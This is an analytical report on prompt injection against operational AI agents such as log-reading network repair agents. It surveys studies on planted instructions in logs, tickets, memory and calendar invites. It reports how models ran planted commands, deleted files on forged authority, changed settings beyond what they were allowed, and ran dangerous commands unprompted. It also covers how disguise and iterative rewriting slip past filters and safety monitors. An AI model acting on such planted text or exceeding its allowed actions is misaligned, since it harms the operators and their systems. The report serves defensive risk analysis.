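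The passive prompt, which banned all fixes, cut unauthorized changes to roughly zero in most models, though Llama broke the ban in 30% of trials. In the Agentjacking tests, agents ran planted code even when told to ignore it. A ban on all fixes is easier to follow than that instruction because the model doesn't need to judge who wrote what. The ban suits only an agent that diagnoses problems without fixing them.

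Encouraging models to act had mixed effects. In the six attacks that aimed to run code, GPT-4o ran the planted code in 28 of 30 trials under the encouraged prompt, up from 22, but Llama's count fell from 29 to 19. Neither Claude model ran the code under any prompt.

### Disguise and claims of authority

Models that caught the obvious attacks failed consistently on the disguised ones. GPT-4o resisted one blatant override in all five trials but obeyed all five times when an attack cited an invented procedure number. Devstral cited the log as its justification, stating "The resolution is documented in the logs" before it widened an access role as the attacker wanted.

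Procedure numbers are persuasive because real operations teams use them, but anyone can type one. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (2026), which examines models that accept a user's claim to be their developer, makes the general point that "a knowledgeable description of a system is not a credential."

Cloudflare's *Prompt Injection Attacks on AI Security Auditors* (2026) provides separate evidence that an attacker can do better with fewer misleading comments. Its researchers added comments vouching for the code's safety to 100 malicious or abusive scripts and asked seven models to classify them. Detection fell to 53% when the comments made up less than 1% of a file. With more than a thousand comments, some models' detection rates rose back towards their original levels, apparently because the repetition looked suspicious. The models were judging code and had no tools to change anything, so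 the study bears more on their judgments than on their actions.

Leong tested whether a claim of authority would lead an agent to delete files. The agent's memory held a record with an instruction to preserve the files and a forged record with an instruction to delete them. When the forged record had an official-looking header, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro deleted the files in every trial. Without the header, GPT-4.1-mini never deleted them, GPT-5.1 did in 36% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did in 62%. In another test, all ten models carried out a casual request that gave a reason but claimed no authority. An authority claim can therefore make an attack more effective, but many models will act on an unverified request without one.

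Models can also accept a claim of authorization because the warning that it is unverified has been lost. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) studied safety monitors, which are models that approve or refuse actions proposed by another agent. The monitor received a risky request, such as giving a contractor access to a dashboard, with a note claiming that the action was authorized. When Hu removed the warning that the claim was unverified, Llama-3.1-8B approved 60% of the risky requests instead of 5%, and Qwen2.5-14B approved 98% instead of 9%. Some other monitors approved nearly everything even with the warning.

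The warning can be lost without an attacker removing it. Hu passed notes carrying a warning through one model that summarised them and another that shortened them for storage, and the models often dropped the warning. At the end of the chain, three monitors approved between 57% and 81% of risky actions, compared with 5% or less when the warning stayed intact. The same loss could occur when Sentry's agent summarises a public error report for Cursor. Telling monitors to reject unverified claims worked for some models, but others remained vulnerable or refused legitimate requests. Most of Hu's monitors were small open-weight models, though two hosted ones, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini, showed the same large shift.

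A genuine credential raises a different problem, because it doesn't show that the speaker's claim is true. In one experiment in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026), an authenticated message with delegated authority made a Claude model 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to take a protected action on a false claim. The increase was similar for true claims, so the credential made the model more likely to act but no better at distinguishing true claims from false ones. A second experiment found no consistent effect. With one cue, Claude's rate of acting on false claims stayed at 0%, and the rate for Nemotron, an Nvidia model, fell from 50% to 0%, though Nemotron also acted less often on true claims.

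### Suspicion without restraint

Shah concludes that detecting an attack and resisting it are distinct abilities. Sonnet flagged an attack in 115 of 160 active trials and ran a dangerous command in 31. Opus flagged an attack in 128 and ran a dangerous command in 25.

These totals don't show that either model flagged an attack and then acted anyway in the same trial. For Sonnet, 115 and 31 add up to 146, which is less than 160, so the two groups of trials need not overlap, and the same is true of Opus. Each model may have acted only in trials where it noticed nothing. Leong's study suggests that flagging a problem and still acting is uncommon in at least one setting. After an instruction to reflect first, only 25 of 509 responses that deleted files also expressed doubt about the request. An earlier version of Leong's paper reported far more recognition, but the keyword search behind that result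 mostly matched negated phrases.

In the most direct example in LogJack, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified a planted command as suspicious, removed the web address that would have received stolen data, and ran the rest. The remaining command changed a stored parameter in what the scenario presented as a production system. In real use, removing the address could make the attack harder for a reviewer to recognize, because the command would lack its most obvious warning sign.

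A model can also disregard an explicit warning. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked the newer Claude Opus 5 to report a colour code for an item or abstain. The model adopted a wrong code from a tool result in 14 of 24 trials, and in 15 of 24 when the result also carried a field marking it as unchecked. When the code was stated in one of the model's own earlier messages instead, the model adopted it in 0 of 22 trials.

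Bronder's next test was evidence against the idea that models give special weight to tool results. When the user announced both records in advance, ordinary text led to the wrong code in 60 of 60 trials and a tool result did so in 57. The rate for tool results also fell to 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the first comparison four days later. In a separate run, the model could call a tool that returned the correct code. It did so in all 144 conversations and never adopted a wrong code. The task was artificial and had no attacker, but it suggests that a model can check the answer when it has a way to, even if it would otherwise accept a false claim.

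### Dangerous commands without an attacker

On LogJack's benign controls, which are logs with nothing planted in them, Llama ran dangerous commands in 22 of 50 trials and Opus 4.6 in 9 of 50. Shah attributes the difference between models to whether they treat operational text as instructions or as information, and argues that this is separate from resistance to attacks. The results for Opus support that view, since it flagged more attacks than any other model but had the second-highest rate of dangerous commands on benign logs.

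The controls also affect how to interpret the influence rates. Opus ran dangerous commands in 15.6% of attack trials and 18% of benign ones, so its influence rate may mostly reflect a general tendency to run such commands, although it did run the planted command in 8.8% of attack trials. Sonnet ran dangerous commands in 19.4% of attack trials and in none of its 50 benign trials, so the planted text is a more likely cause in its case. The comparison is rough because the attack and benign logs describe different incidents.

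*Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark for agents that respond to incidents, reports that Ji and colleagues found coding agents overstepped a boundary on their actions in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs when their instructions for infrastructure work were underspecified. So even if the retail chain removed every planted sentence from the Leeds ticket, the agent might still change settings the engineer hadn't approved.

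### Why the filters missed the planted text

Shah also ran the attacks through filters that look for prompt injection. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield detected 1 of 32, the one with the most blatant override. Google's Model Armor detected none. An open-source classifier from ProtectAI detected 1 and wrongly flagged one control. Amazon's Bedrock filter doesn't inspect tool results, so it couldn't detect these attacks on their way in.

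The filters detected the same planted text when Shah presented it without the log formatting. Shah calls the effect "contextual camouflage." On this explanation, filters learn from examples that directly tell a model to disregard earlier instructions. Timestamps, severity levels, service names and traces of failed code make a passage look different from those examples, and an invented runbook number adds to the effect. This fits the results, but the isolated text was also shorter, and a filter might miss a planted sentence because harmless text surrounds it. Shah's tests do not separate the two causes.

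Google told Shah that its vulnerability reward programme doesn't cover bypasses of its safety filters. In *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, its description of the Gemini agent, Google accepts that no detector catches every injection attempt and that system prompts alone can't solve the problem.

### The limits of LogJack and tests of newer models

Shah, the sole author of LogJack, wrote every attack by hand and assigned the difficulty levels subjectively. He scored the results with regular expressions, text patterns that match known kinds of dangerous command, and did not validate them against human judgement. The scoring method can greatly affect results. In Leong's study, the average rate of deletion calls across 50 wordings and 29 models was 1.2%, 12.9% or 20.2%, depending on which calls counted. Shah's agents could also attempt arbitrary commands, whereas a company might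 allow far fewer. Because the test software intercepted the commands, LogJack measures attempts and can't establish whether a real system would have accepted them.

Shah's confidence intervals may also be too narrow. The upper limit of 2.3% for Sonnet's 0% treats the 160 trials as independent, but they were five repetitions of 32 attacks, and a model that resists an attack once will probably resist it again. If each attack counted only once, the same method would put the upper limit at about 11%.

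In a later study, *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models, including GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6, longer command-line tasks and planted text in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output and archives. Attacks succeeded in 3.2% to 41.9% of runs, depending on the model. The average was 19.6% when an LLM judged the results and 15.4% when a program checked for signs of the attack. Models with higher scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning were only slightly more resistant (a correlation of −0.28), so choosing a more capable model is not a dependable way to improve safety.

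Some of the newest models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites Anthropic's own documentation, which reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 browser scenarios. On a broader test by Gray Swan, an AI safety company, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes Gray Swan's public tracker, in which attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for another open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. OpenAI likewise claims in *GPT-Red* (2026) that its latest models have saturated the commonly used tests, and it now trains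 against an automated attacker.

These figures are good news for companies that can choose their model, but they may not carry over to operations. Browsing agents rarely need to obey a web page, whereas an agent that repairs networks must often act on what it finds in a ticket. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, also warns that attackers now use long, code-like passages that models mistake for genuine instructions. Much of an ordinary log looks like those passages. Nobody appears to have published LogJack results for Opus 5 or Gemini 4.

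Fixed tests also leave out the attacker's ability to revise. NIST, the US standards agency, summarises a public competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Nguyen and colleagues report that over 8,000 attempts succeeded, or roughly 3%, and that every model was hijacked at least once. Persistence may help explain why Sonnet 4.6 ran none of LogJack's planted commands but usually made the attacker's DNS change in the Ghostjacking tests. Shah tried 32 prepared texts in LogJack, while Tenet kept rewriting its Ghostjacking text until the model accepted it, though the software and the task also differed.

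## Why more untrusted content raises the chance of failure

An agent that ignores 19 out of 20 planted instructions will still make an unauthorized change if it reads enough of them, and a single such change can open a firewall. Operational agents read perhaps a thousand log entries, tickets and alerts a day, so a small risk per item can become a large risk over a year.

Four effects could make the risk grow with the amount of untrusted content. The agent reads more items, and more people can write to it. Attackers get more attempts and can revise their text after each failure. Planted text can stay in the agent's memory and reappear in later sessions. A longer context (all the text the model receives at once) might weaken the influence of the operator's original instructions. The evidence is strong for revised attempts and limited for memory. The little evidence on long contexts suggests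 the opposite effect.

### The exposure formula

Let $q$ be the probability that an item contains an aimed injection, which is a planted instruction to do something the agent has the tools to do. Let $s$ be the agent's susceptibility to the injections it reads. The risk per item is $p = qs$. If the items are independent, the agent gets through $N$ of them without a failure with probability $(1-p)^N$, so

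$$P(\text{at least one failure}) = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

In an invented example for the retail chain, one item in 10,000 contains an aimed injection, the agent acts on 5% of the injections it reads, and it reads 1,000 items a day. The risk per item is then 1 in 200,000, and the chance of a failure on any one day is about 0.5%, which many managers would accept. The chance of at least one failure passes 50% on day 139 and reaches about 71% after 250 working days, when the agent has read 250,000 items.

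When $p$ is small, the formula is close to $1 - e^{-sqN}$. The product $qN$ is the expected number of aimed injections the agent reads, which is 25 a year in this example. Dividing $s$, $q$ or $N$ by ten cuts the year's risk to about 12%.

The numbers in this formula are hard to estimate. Susceptibility in LogJack ranged from 0% to 86%, depending on the model, and the evidence for $q$ is even thinner. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected real injections from web pages that a deployed browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They examined about 1.09 million pages and judged that 58,036 (5.3%) contained an injection. But a classifier or a text search had already flagged all the pages they examined as suspicious, so the share among ordinary pages must be much lower. Many of the injections would also be harmless to a network agent. In the finished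 collection, which also includes older test cases, 43% of the attacked pages had injections meant to cause an unauthorized action. Most of the others were meant to disrupt the task or extract data.

### Correlated failures

Treating attacks as independent is unrealistic. Suppose the 25 injections in the example are copies of one text, which the model either always follows or never follows. If there is a 5% chance that the text works, the average susceptibility is still 5%, but the chance of at least one failure during the year falls from 71% to about 5%. The expected number of failures remains 1.25, because the company has a 95% chance of no unauthorized changes and a 5% chance of about 25.

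GPT-4o was similarly all-or-nothing on two of LogJack's attacks.

Attackers may also concentrate on a few targets. If one in ten companies receives 250 injections and the rest receive none, the average is still 25 per company. With a susceptibility of 5% and independent attempts, each targeted company is almost certain to suffer a failure, while the others are safe.

Whatever the pattern of correlation, the chance of at least one failure stays between two limits:

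$$\max_i p_i \ \le\ P(\text{at least one failure})\ \le\ \sum_i p_i$$

The chance of a failure in a given period is at least the risk from the most dangerous item and at most the expected number of failures. The upper limit holds because every period with a failure adds at least one to the count, so the average count per period can't be smaller than the chance of a failure.

For one day in the invented example, the sum is 0.5%, nearly the same as the formula's answer, so correlation can make the day safer than the formula implies but hardly any riskier. For the whole year the sum is 1.25, which is not a useful limit because a probability can't exceed 1. The limit also depends on having the right value of $p$ for every item, and an attacker who learns from failures can raise $p$.

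### Repeated and revised attempts

Chen and colleagues measured what such an attacker gains. They gave seven browser agents 1,024 tasks in a sandbox, a closed test system with its own pages, files, messages and made-up private data. The first attempt on each task used an unchanged injection from their collection. If it failed, one model reviewed the agent's run to find out why, and another rewrote the injection. The software then reset the sandbox and tried again, up to 64 times. They used a check fixed in advance to determine whether the attack had reached its goal.

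The third column below applies the exposure formula to the first-attempt rate. The last column covers only attacks that had to change something in the application, such as its stored data, rather than corrupt the agent's answer.

| Agent's model | First attempt | What 64 independent tries would give | Up to 64 revised attempts | Up to 64 revised attempts, state-changing goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
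| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73.4% | 30.66% | 7.90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27.0% | 65.23% | 28.52% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 31.5% | 78.81% | 59.45% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85.1% | 92.87% | 83.51% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 92.7% | 93.55% | 82.13% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 2.93% | 85.1% | 95.02% | 90.03% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.59% | 31.5% | 95.41% | 91.41% |

The formula gives a figure that is far too high for Sonnet 5 and far too low for GPT-5.5. It leaves out two factors that have opposite effects.

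Some combinations of task and goal are much easier to attack than others, and extra attempts on the hard ones achieve little. Sonnet 5's first-attempt rate of 2.05% means that the attack worked on 21 tasks, which doesn't mean that every task had a 2.05% chance. If those 21 tasks were always vulnerable and the others never were, sending the same text 64 times would still succeed on only 21. The agents also tended to fail on the same tasks. All seven agents failed on 284 tasks, about 90% of those on which Sonnet 5 failed.

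The other reason is that revision improves the text, as the upper limit from the previous section shows for GPT-5.5. Sixty-four attempts at 0.49% each add up to 31%. If every attempt had kept the first one's success rate, the attacks could have succeeded on at most 31% of the tasks, however the attempts were correlated. They succeeded on 65%, so the rewritten versions must have worked more often than the originals.

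For Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the two errors happen to cancel after 64 attempts, but after eight the formula gives 28% and the actual rate was 78.91%.

Given these results, single-attempt scores are a bad basis for choosing a model. GPT-5.5 failed about a quarter as often as Sonnet 5 on the first attempt, but more than twice as often after revision.

The results for state-changing goals are the most relevant to an agent that edits firewall rules. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 failed on 40.57% and 81.43% of tasks when an attack only had to distort an answer, but did much better on state-changing goals. The other five models still failed on 59% to 91% of the state-changing tasks. The paper gives no separate first-attempt rates for these goals, so the formula can't be used for comparison here.

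*IterInject* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of revising an attack from the effect of starting with a better disguise. It used 120 attacks from a benchmark, each meant to make an agent running Qwen3.5-27B take a harmful action. The plain instruction never worked. Revision alone succeeded 18% of the time, a better disguise alone 24%, and the two together 67%. Across four models and all the attacks in the benchmark, the full method succeeded 33% to 90% of the time, compared with 0% to 3.6% for the benchmark's own fixed wording.

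The conditions in both studies favor the attacker, who gets information about each failed run and can try again on an agent with no record of the earlier attempts. An outsider who plants text in the Leeds tickets would usually see little of the agent's response, and sixty failed attempts could leave sixty strange tickets for somebody to notice. But an attacker can make the failed attempts in private, as Tenet did with Ghostjacking, so a company might receive only the version that works.

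A filter that catches most injections in their original form does less well against rewritten versions. *BrowseSafe++* tested its own detector in front of Flash-Lite, and the detector blocked 94.53% of the pages carrying the original injections. Attacks still succeeded on 60.35% of tasks within eight attempts, compared with 78.91% without the detector, and on 84.18% within 64 attempts, compared with 93.55%. Nearly all of the successes with the detector in place came from rewritten pages that it had let through.

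The user may not notice an attack. In 182 of the 194 successful state-changing attacks against the guarded agent, the agent also finished the user's task.

### Repeated attempts in system cards

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. Several of Anthropic's system cards give attack success rates for different numbers of attempts, which is more informative than a single rate.

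The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives an early example from a Gray Swan benchmark. A single strong attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time, and the rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the last two rates would have been about 38% and 99%. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes figures from the Opus 5 card that show the same gap for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A single attempt on Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time and 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time, compared with 38% if the attempts had been independent. Differences in difficulty between the test scenarios would explain both gaps, since extra attempts help little on a scenario where the attack hardly ever works.

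On the same benchmark, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Opus 5 and 5.9% against its Sonnet 5. They succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark, the most resistant model not made by Anthropic, 20.8% against GPT-5.5, and 30.4% and 43.9% against the two smaller versions of GPT-5.6. Anthropic published this comparison, which favors its own models over its competitors'. But Sonnet 5 also did better than GPT-5.5 in *BrowseSafe++* once the attacks were adaptive, which is some independent support for that part of the ranking.

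If at least one of 15 independent attempts succeeds 2.0% of the time, the success rate per attempt is about 0.13%. Using that rate instead of the 5% susceptibility in the invented example lowers the chance of a failure over the year from 71% to about 3%. This assumes that the rate would carry over from Gray Swan's scenarios to router logs, which is a big assumption.

How often attacks succeed against a model can vary greatly with the kind of work it does. VentureBeat reported figures for Opus 4.6 from the system card Anthropic published in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attack attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning switched off, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Anthropic's added safeguards reduced that chance to 57.1%. In LogJack's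 tests with cloud logs, Opus 4.6 ran the planted command in 8.8% of trials, which falls between the two single-attempt rates. A network team should therefore be wary of taking its value of $s$ from a test of browsing or coding.

Anthropic's newer models may resist prompt injection somewhat better. Anthropic's *System Card* for Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt-injection test it covers. It also reports that Opus 5.5 refused openly malicious requests less often than any other model tested, which is a separate weakness. Anthropic has since released two more models, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

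OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 gives a single score for known attacks and no results for repeated attempts, according to VentureBeat's comparison of the companies' safety documents. The 15-attempt figures above for OpenAI's models come from Anthropic's card for Opus 5.

A long run of failed attacks is encouraging but limited evidence of a system's safety. Willison (2026), the programmer who coined the term prompt injection, discusses 6,000 failed attempts on an AI assistant. If the attempts were independent, that record would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 1 in 2,000. Willison objects that a more sophisticated attacker might use a method that none of the 6,000 attempts used, and no number of failures by other people rules that out. He agrees that training has made these attacks much harder, but he still wouldn't deploy a system in which a successful attack could do irreversible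 damage.

### Planted text that stays in memory

Some agents keep notes between sessions. The Leeds agent might record each fault it finds and the repair that worked, then check these notes when a new ticket arrives. If a planted repair gets into the notes, the agent reads it again in later sessions without the attacker sending anything more.

If the agent reads the planted text $R$ times and each reading is independent, the chance that it acts at least once is

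$$1 - (1-s)^R$$

If an agent has a 5% chance of acting on an untrusted note each time it reads it, and the readings are independent, the chance that it acts on the note at least once in 20 readings is 64%. The real figure could be as low as 5%, because the same model reads the same words every time. It would be closer to 64% if the sessions differed a great deal. For example, a note about a firewall rule may seem irrelevant while the agent is investigating packet loss but match the next ticket exactly.

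Storing the text also hides where it came from. A sentence from a stranger's ticket reply becomes part of the agent's own notes, perhaps without the warning that nobody had verified it. The models in Hu's experiments often dropped such warnings.

Leong's file-deletion tests suggest that planted memories would be dangerous, but Leong supplied the forged record, so the tests don't show how likely planted text is to enter an agent's memory during ordinary work or how long it would stay there. Real attackers don't seem to concentrate on persistence yet. In *BrowseSafe++*, the researchers classed the attack's goal as persistence or stored state on only 734 of the 38,675 attacked pages. The collection comes from browsing, though, and an agent that keeps its own runbook would be a more attractive target.

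### Planted text that comes late in a run

In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, Rashidi (2026) found that injections worked better early in a GPT-4o-mini agent's run than late. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the operator's instructions lost influence as tool results piled up. The agent had 20 office tasks, such as finding a report or checking someone's permissions. Rashidi planted an instruction in the first tool result, then repeated the tasks with the instruction in the second result, and so on up to the fifth.

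The planted text succeeded in 60% of runs when it was in the first position, but in none when it was in the fourth or fifth. In most of the runs where it appeared later, however, the agent finished before reaching it.

| Position of the planted text | Attacks that succeeded | Runs that reached the text | Share of those runs that obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool result | 12 of 20 | 18 | 67% |
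| Second | 4 of 20 | 7 | 57% |
| Third | 2 of 20 | 7 | 29% |
| Fourth | 0 of 20 | 4 | 0% |
| Fifth | 0 of 20 | 1 | 0% |

Every task needed at most three tools, so the agent reached the fourth and fifth positions only when it made unnecessary calls. The 0% at those positions therefore doesn't show that an agent making forty calls to trace a fault would be safe.

The last column is more interesting because it counts only runs in which the agent read the injection. Rashidi suggests that earlier harmless results may make the model's task clearer, so a planted instruction looks out of place. This is possible, but the samples are very small. An exact test comparing 12 of 18 with 2 of 7 gives a p-value of about 0.18, so chance could easily produce the difference. The runs that reached the third result also involved different tasks from the runs that stopped early. Rashidi proposes padding the context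 with neutral tool results, which would test the explanation directly.

Raising the limit from three tool calls to seven changed almost nothing in the study, because the agent stopped when it had an answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 never obeyed an injection at any position. When the injection was in the first tool result, Haiku called no tools in nine of the 20 runs, so it never saw the injection in those runs. Rashidi argues that Haiku's failure rate would move towards GPT-4o-mini's 60% if a job forced it to use tools. But Haiku used tools in the other 11 runs and resisted every time, which puts the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for its failure rate at about 28%.

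These results don't show what happens when an agent has spent hours reading logs, because the tasks were short and GPT-4o-mini is an old, small model. More planted text may even help the defender in some cases. Heavy repetition seemed to make some of Cloudflare's code auditors suspicious.

Rashidi's data also offer a rough check on the exposure formula. The attack's success rates at the first three positions were 60%, 20% and 10%. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one attempt would work on a given task is 71%. The upper limit is the sum of the three rates, 90%. The attack succeeded in at least one position on 15 of the 20 tasks, or 75%. This is close to the formula's 71%, but Rashidi calculated it from separate runs rather than planting text in every result of a single run. An agent that met three planted instructions together might obey the first, or might find the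 repetition suspicious.

Neither Rashidi's study nor *BrowseSafe++* varied the number of untrusted items an agent read while keeping everything else the same. The estimated risk from a year's reading therefore depends on using the formula to extrapolate from the risk of one item.

### Who can write to the agent

The formula uses an average value of $q$, which can hide where the danger comes from. Suppose 990 of the Leeds agent's 1,000 daily items are readings from the company's own equipment that no outsider can influence. The other ten are ticket replies that anyone can send by email, and one in 100 of those contains an aimed injection. The agent receives an average of 0.1 injections a day, as in the first example, and the daily risk is again about 0.5%, but all of that risk comes from the ten ticket replies.

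More generally, a separate term for each source $j$ gives

$$\text{expected failures} = s\sum_j q_j N_j$$

With these numbers, doubling the ticket replies would double the risk if the new ones were as likely to contain an injection, while doubling the equipment readings would add nothing to it. When the agent has room for only a sample of the available items, extra harmless ones can even reduce the risk, because the agent is less likely to pick up the planted one.

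Internal and outside sources are sometimes harder to separate than in this example. Some text from a company's own equipment includes words supplied by outsiders, such as the device names in the Leeds router log or the browser header in Tenet's attack. An outsider with a stolen staff account can also write through an internal source. The useful test is therefore who could have influenced each field's wording, regardless of which machine produced the record.

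Real injections often appear in places where other people can write. User-generated blocks, shared documents and messages account for 57% of the attacked pages in *BrowseSafe++*. This fits how injections work, since someone has to put the injection where the agent will read it. It doesn't prove that these places are riskier per page, because they may also make up a large share of what browser agents read.

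Attackers can also add to the volume of untrusted content themselves in any source open to outsiders. Someone who can send one ticket reply can usually send a hundred, and revise them. A company can limit how many replies it accepts from each sender, but an attacker can get around the limit by using several addresses. Separating the reading of untrusted content from write access helps more, because it reduces what a successful injection can do, however many attempts the attacker makes.

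For the retail chain, the number of new log lines is therefore a poor guide to the risk of connecting another data source. Adding a thousand traffic counters would not raise the chance of a planted instruction, because each counter returns only a number. Connecting the help desk's inbox might add only ten messages a day, but it would raise that chance because anyone with an email account could write them.

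## What a changed setting can do afterwards

Suppose one of those emails works, and the Leeds agent adds a firewall rule that admits traffic from an outside address. Unlike a router restart, the rule has a lasting effect, and it applies to all traffic that reaches the router, not just the traffic the ticket was about. The attacker can use it to get back in next week without planting more text or involving the agent. An engineer who later reads the router's configuration will see one more rule in a long list, added by an account that routinely adds them.

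Security specialists call this persistence. ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems, defines it in the entry *Persistence* as techniques for keeping access across restarts, changed credentials and other interruptions. The Leeds rule would normally survive a restart of the router, and would also survive a change to the agent's password.

The damage from a wrong setting depends on how many systems rely on it and how long it lasts. If it harms each of $n$ dependent systems at a steady rate $h$, then

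$$\text{harm} = h\,n\,(T_{\text{find}} + T_{\text{undo}})$$

where $T_{\text{find}}$ is the time until someone identifies the setting as the cause, and $T_{\text{undo}}$ is the time it then takes to correct it and recover. The formula leaves out harm that outlasts the setting. If the attacker used the open firewall to copy customer records, deleting the rule won't get them back.

### Traffic routing

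DNS records and routing tables determine where traffic goes, so a wrong entry can send a company's traffic to a stranger, as the DNS edit in the Ghostjacking demonstration could have. Redirected email may do the most harm, because many services let users reset a password through an emailed link, and whoever receives the company's email may be able to take over its accounts on those services. If the attacker also forwards the messages to the real mail server, staff may not notice. Restoring the old record takes one edit, but other networks keep copies of DNS answers for minutes or hours, and some traffic will go to the wrong address until those copies expire.

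A routing change can also cause trouble far from where it was made. In June 2026 a fire at another company's data centre in Delhi forced Google to reroute traffic. Google Cloud (2026) reports that demand then exceeded capacity in the region, causing intermittent delays. It also reports that service returned to normal on 26 June, more than two weeks later. Google made that change deliberately and probably had little choice, but an agent that reroutes traffic because of a planted claim about a faulty link could overload the remaining links in the same way.

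### Access rights

Suppose planted text leads an agent to give a contractor's account permission to read payroll files. The account can then read them without any further action by the agent. The access system is working correctly when it allows this, and nothing breaks, so nobody files a ticket. The company may not discover the extra permission until someone reviews account permissions, perhaps months later.

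Removing the permission is quick, but finding out what someone did with it can take much longer. The account may have copied files or, if the permission was broad enough, granted access to other accounts, which the company must also find.

### Monitoring thresholds

An alert threshold is the value at which a monitoring system notifies someone, such as 2% packet loss on the Leeds link. Engineers often raise thresholds to reduce false alarms, so a ticket reply that recommends a higher value looks ordinary. If the agent raises the Leeds threshold to 40%, the link works as before, but when it later starts losing 20% of its packets, nobody receives an alert.

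A raised alert threshold lengthens $T_{\text{find}}$ for other problems, so an attacker could use it to hide a further step. The raised threshold is also hard to notice, because its only symptom is a missing alert.

### Physical devices

In *Invitation Is All You Need*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) showed that planted text can make an assistant operate equipment in a home. They tested Google's Gemini assistants on their own accounts, hiding instructions in calendar invitations, emails and shared documents. The attacks on home devices used invitations. When the user asked about upcoming events and then thanked the assistant, Gemini opened the windows, switched on the boiler or turned on the lights. One part of Gemini read the calendar and another controlled the home, so the planted text had to pass between them, as it did from Seer to Cursor.

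The researchers rated each attack on a scale adapted from a security standard for cars. Impact has five levels: negligible, minor, moderate, severe and critical. An attack gets the highest level it reaches on any of four counts, which are money, daily operations, safety and privacy. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for the equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge, preparation time and user involvement that the attack requires, with higher scores for easier attacks. For the home devices this gives

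$$\frac{3+2+3+2+3+2}{6} = 2.5$$

which is just above the cut-off of 2.4 for "very likely". A grid then combines impact and likelihood into a risk rating that runs from very low to critical.

Nassi and colleagues rated opening the windows as a critical risk, because a burglar could climb in and someone could photograph the occupant. They rated the boiler and the lights as high risks. They state that 73% of the threats they analysed were high or worse, although their list gives 10 out of 14, or 71%.

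The researchers rated the operational impact of all three home attacks as minor because the attacks are easy to reverse. But the overall rating is the highest of the four levels, so a dangerous attack is rated no lower for being easy to reverse. They also note that someone who is away may not discover a running boiler for hours or days. Because of that delay, they raised the financial impact rating from negligible to minor, which is reasonable for a flat but would be far too low for a cold store full of food.

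The researchers informed Google in February 2025. Google responded with stricter handling of web links, classifiers that look for planted instructions, and confirmation prompts for sensitive actions such as device control. It then reran the original attacks and variations of them in its own tests. In its statement, Google called the scenarios "theoretical", although the attacks had worked on live products. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* describes such attacks as "exceedingly rare" but quotes Google's Andy Wen as saying the problem will be "with us for a while".

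A wrong setting in a physical system can also stay hidden until an emergency. In October 2026, one of Google's UK data centres lost mains power and its backup generators didn't start. According to Google Cloud, the generators' controller was checking the voltage on a supply line that engineers had disconnected for repairs. The line was still live on the far side of the open switch, so the controller registered healthy power and sent no start signal. The batteries ran out within minutes, and the disruption lasted just over six hours. No agent or attacker was involved, but if an agent introduced a similar fault, an engineer who checked the next day that the site was running normally would find nothing wrong.

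### The agent's own configuration

An agent's settings include its standing instructions, the sources it consults and the tools it may call. If the agent can edit the files that hold them, planted text can change how it behaves from then on. ATLAS lists this as technique AML.T0081, added in version 5.0.0 of its data in October 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* explains that such a change can outlast a single agent and affects every agent that shares the configuration. The change may also weaken the controls that restrict what those agents do.

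If the retail chain runs an agent in every store from one shared configuration, a ticket in Leeds could alter the agents in all the other stores, even though those agents never read it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), an analysis of add-on packages for agents, similarly notes that a configuration change by one add-on affects everything a single agent does afterwards, including work unrelated to the add-on.

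Attackers have already used agents' settings in this way, though with malware that spread as ordinary code and did not depend on any decision by a model. In May 2026 the malware, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, compromised about 323 packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. It also wrote itself into the startup settings of coding agents so that it ran again in later sessions. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) concludes that clearing the conversation or replacing the model was not enough to remove it, and that companies had to inspect and rebuild the startup settings.

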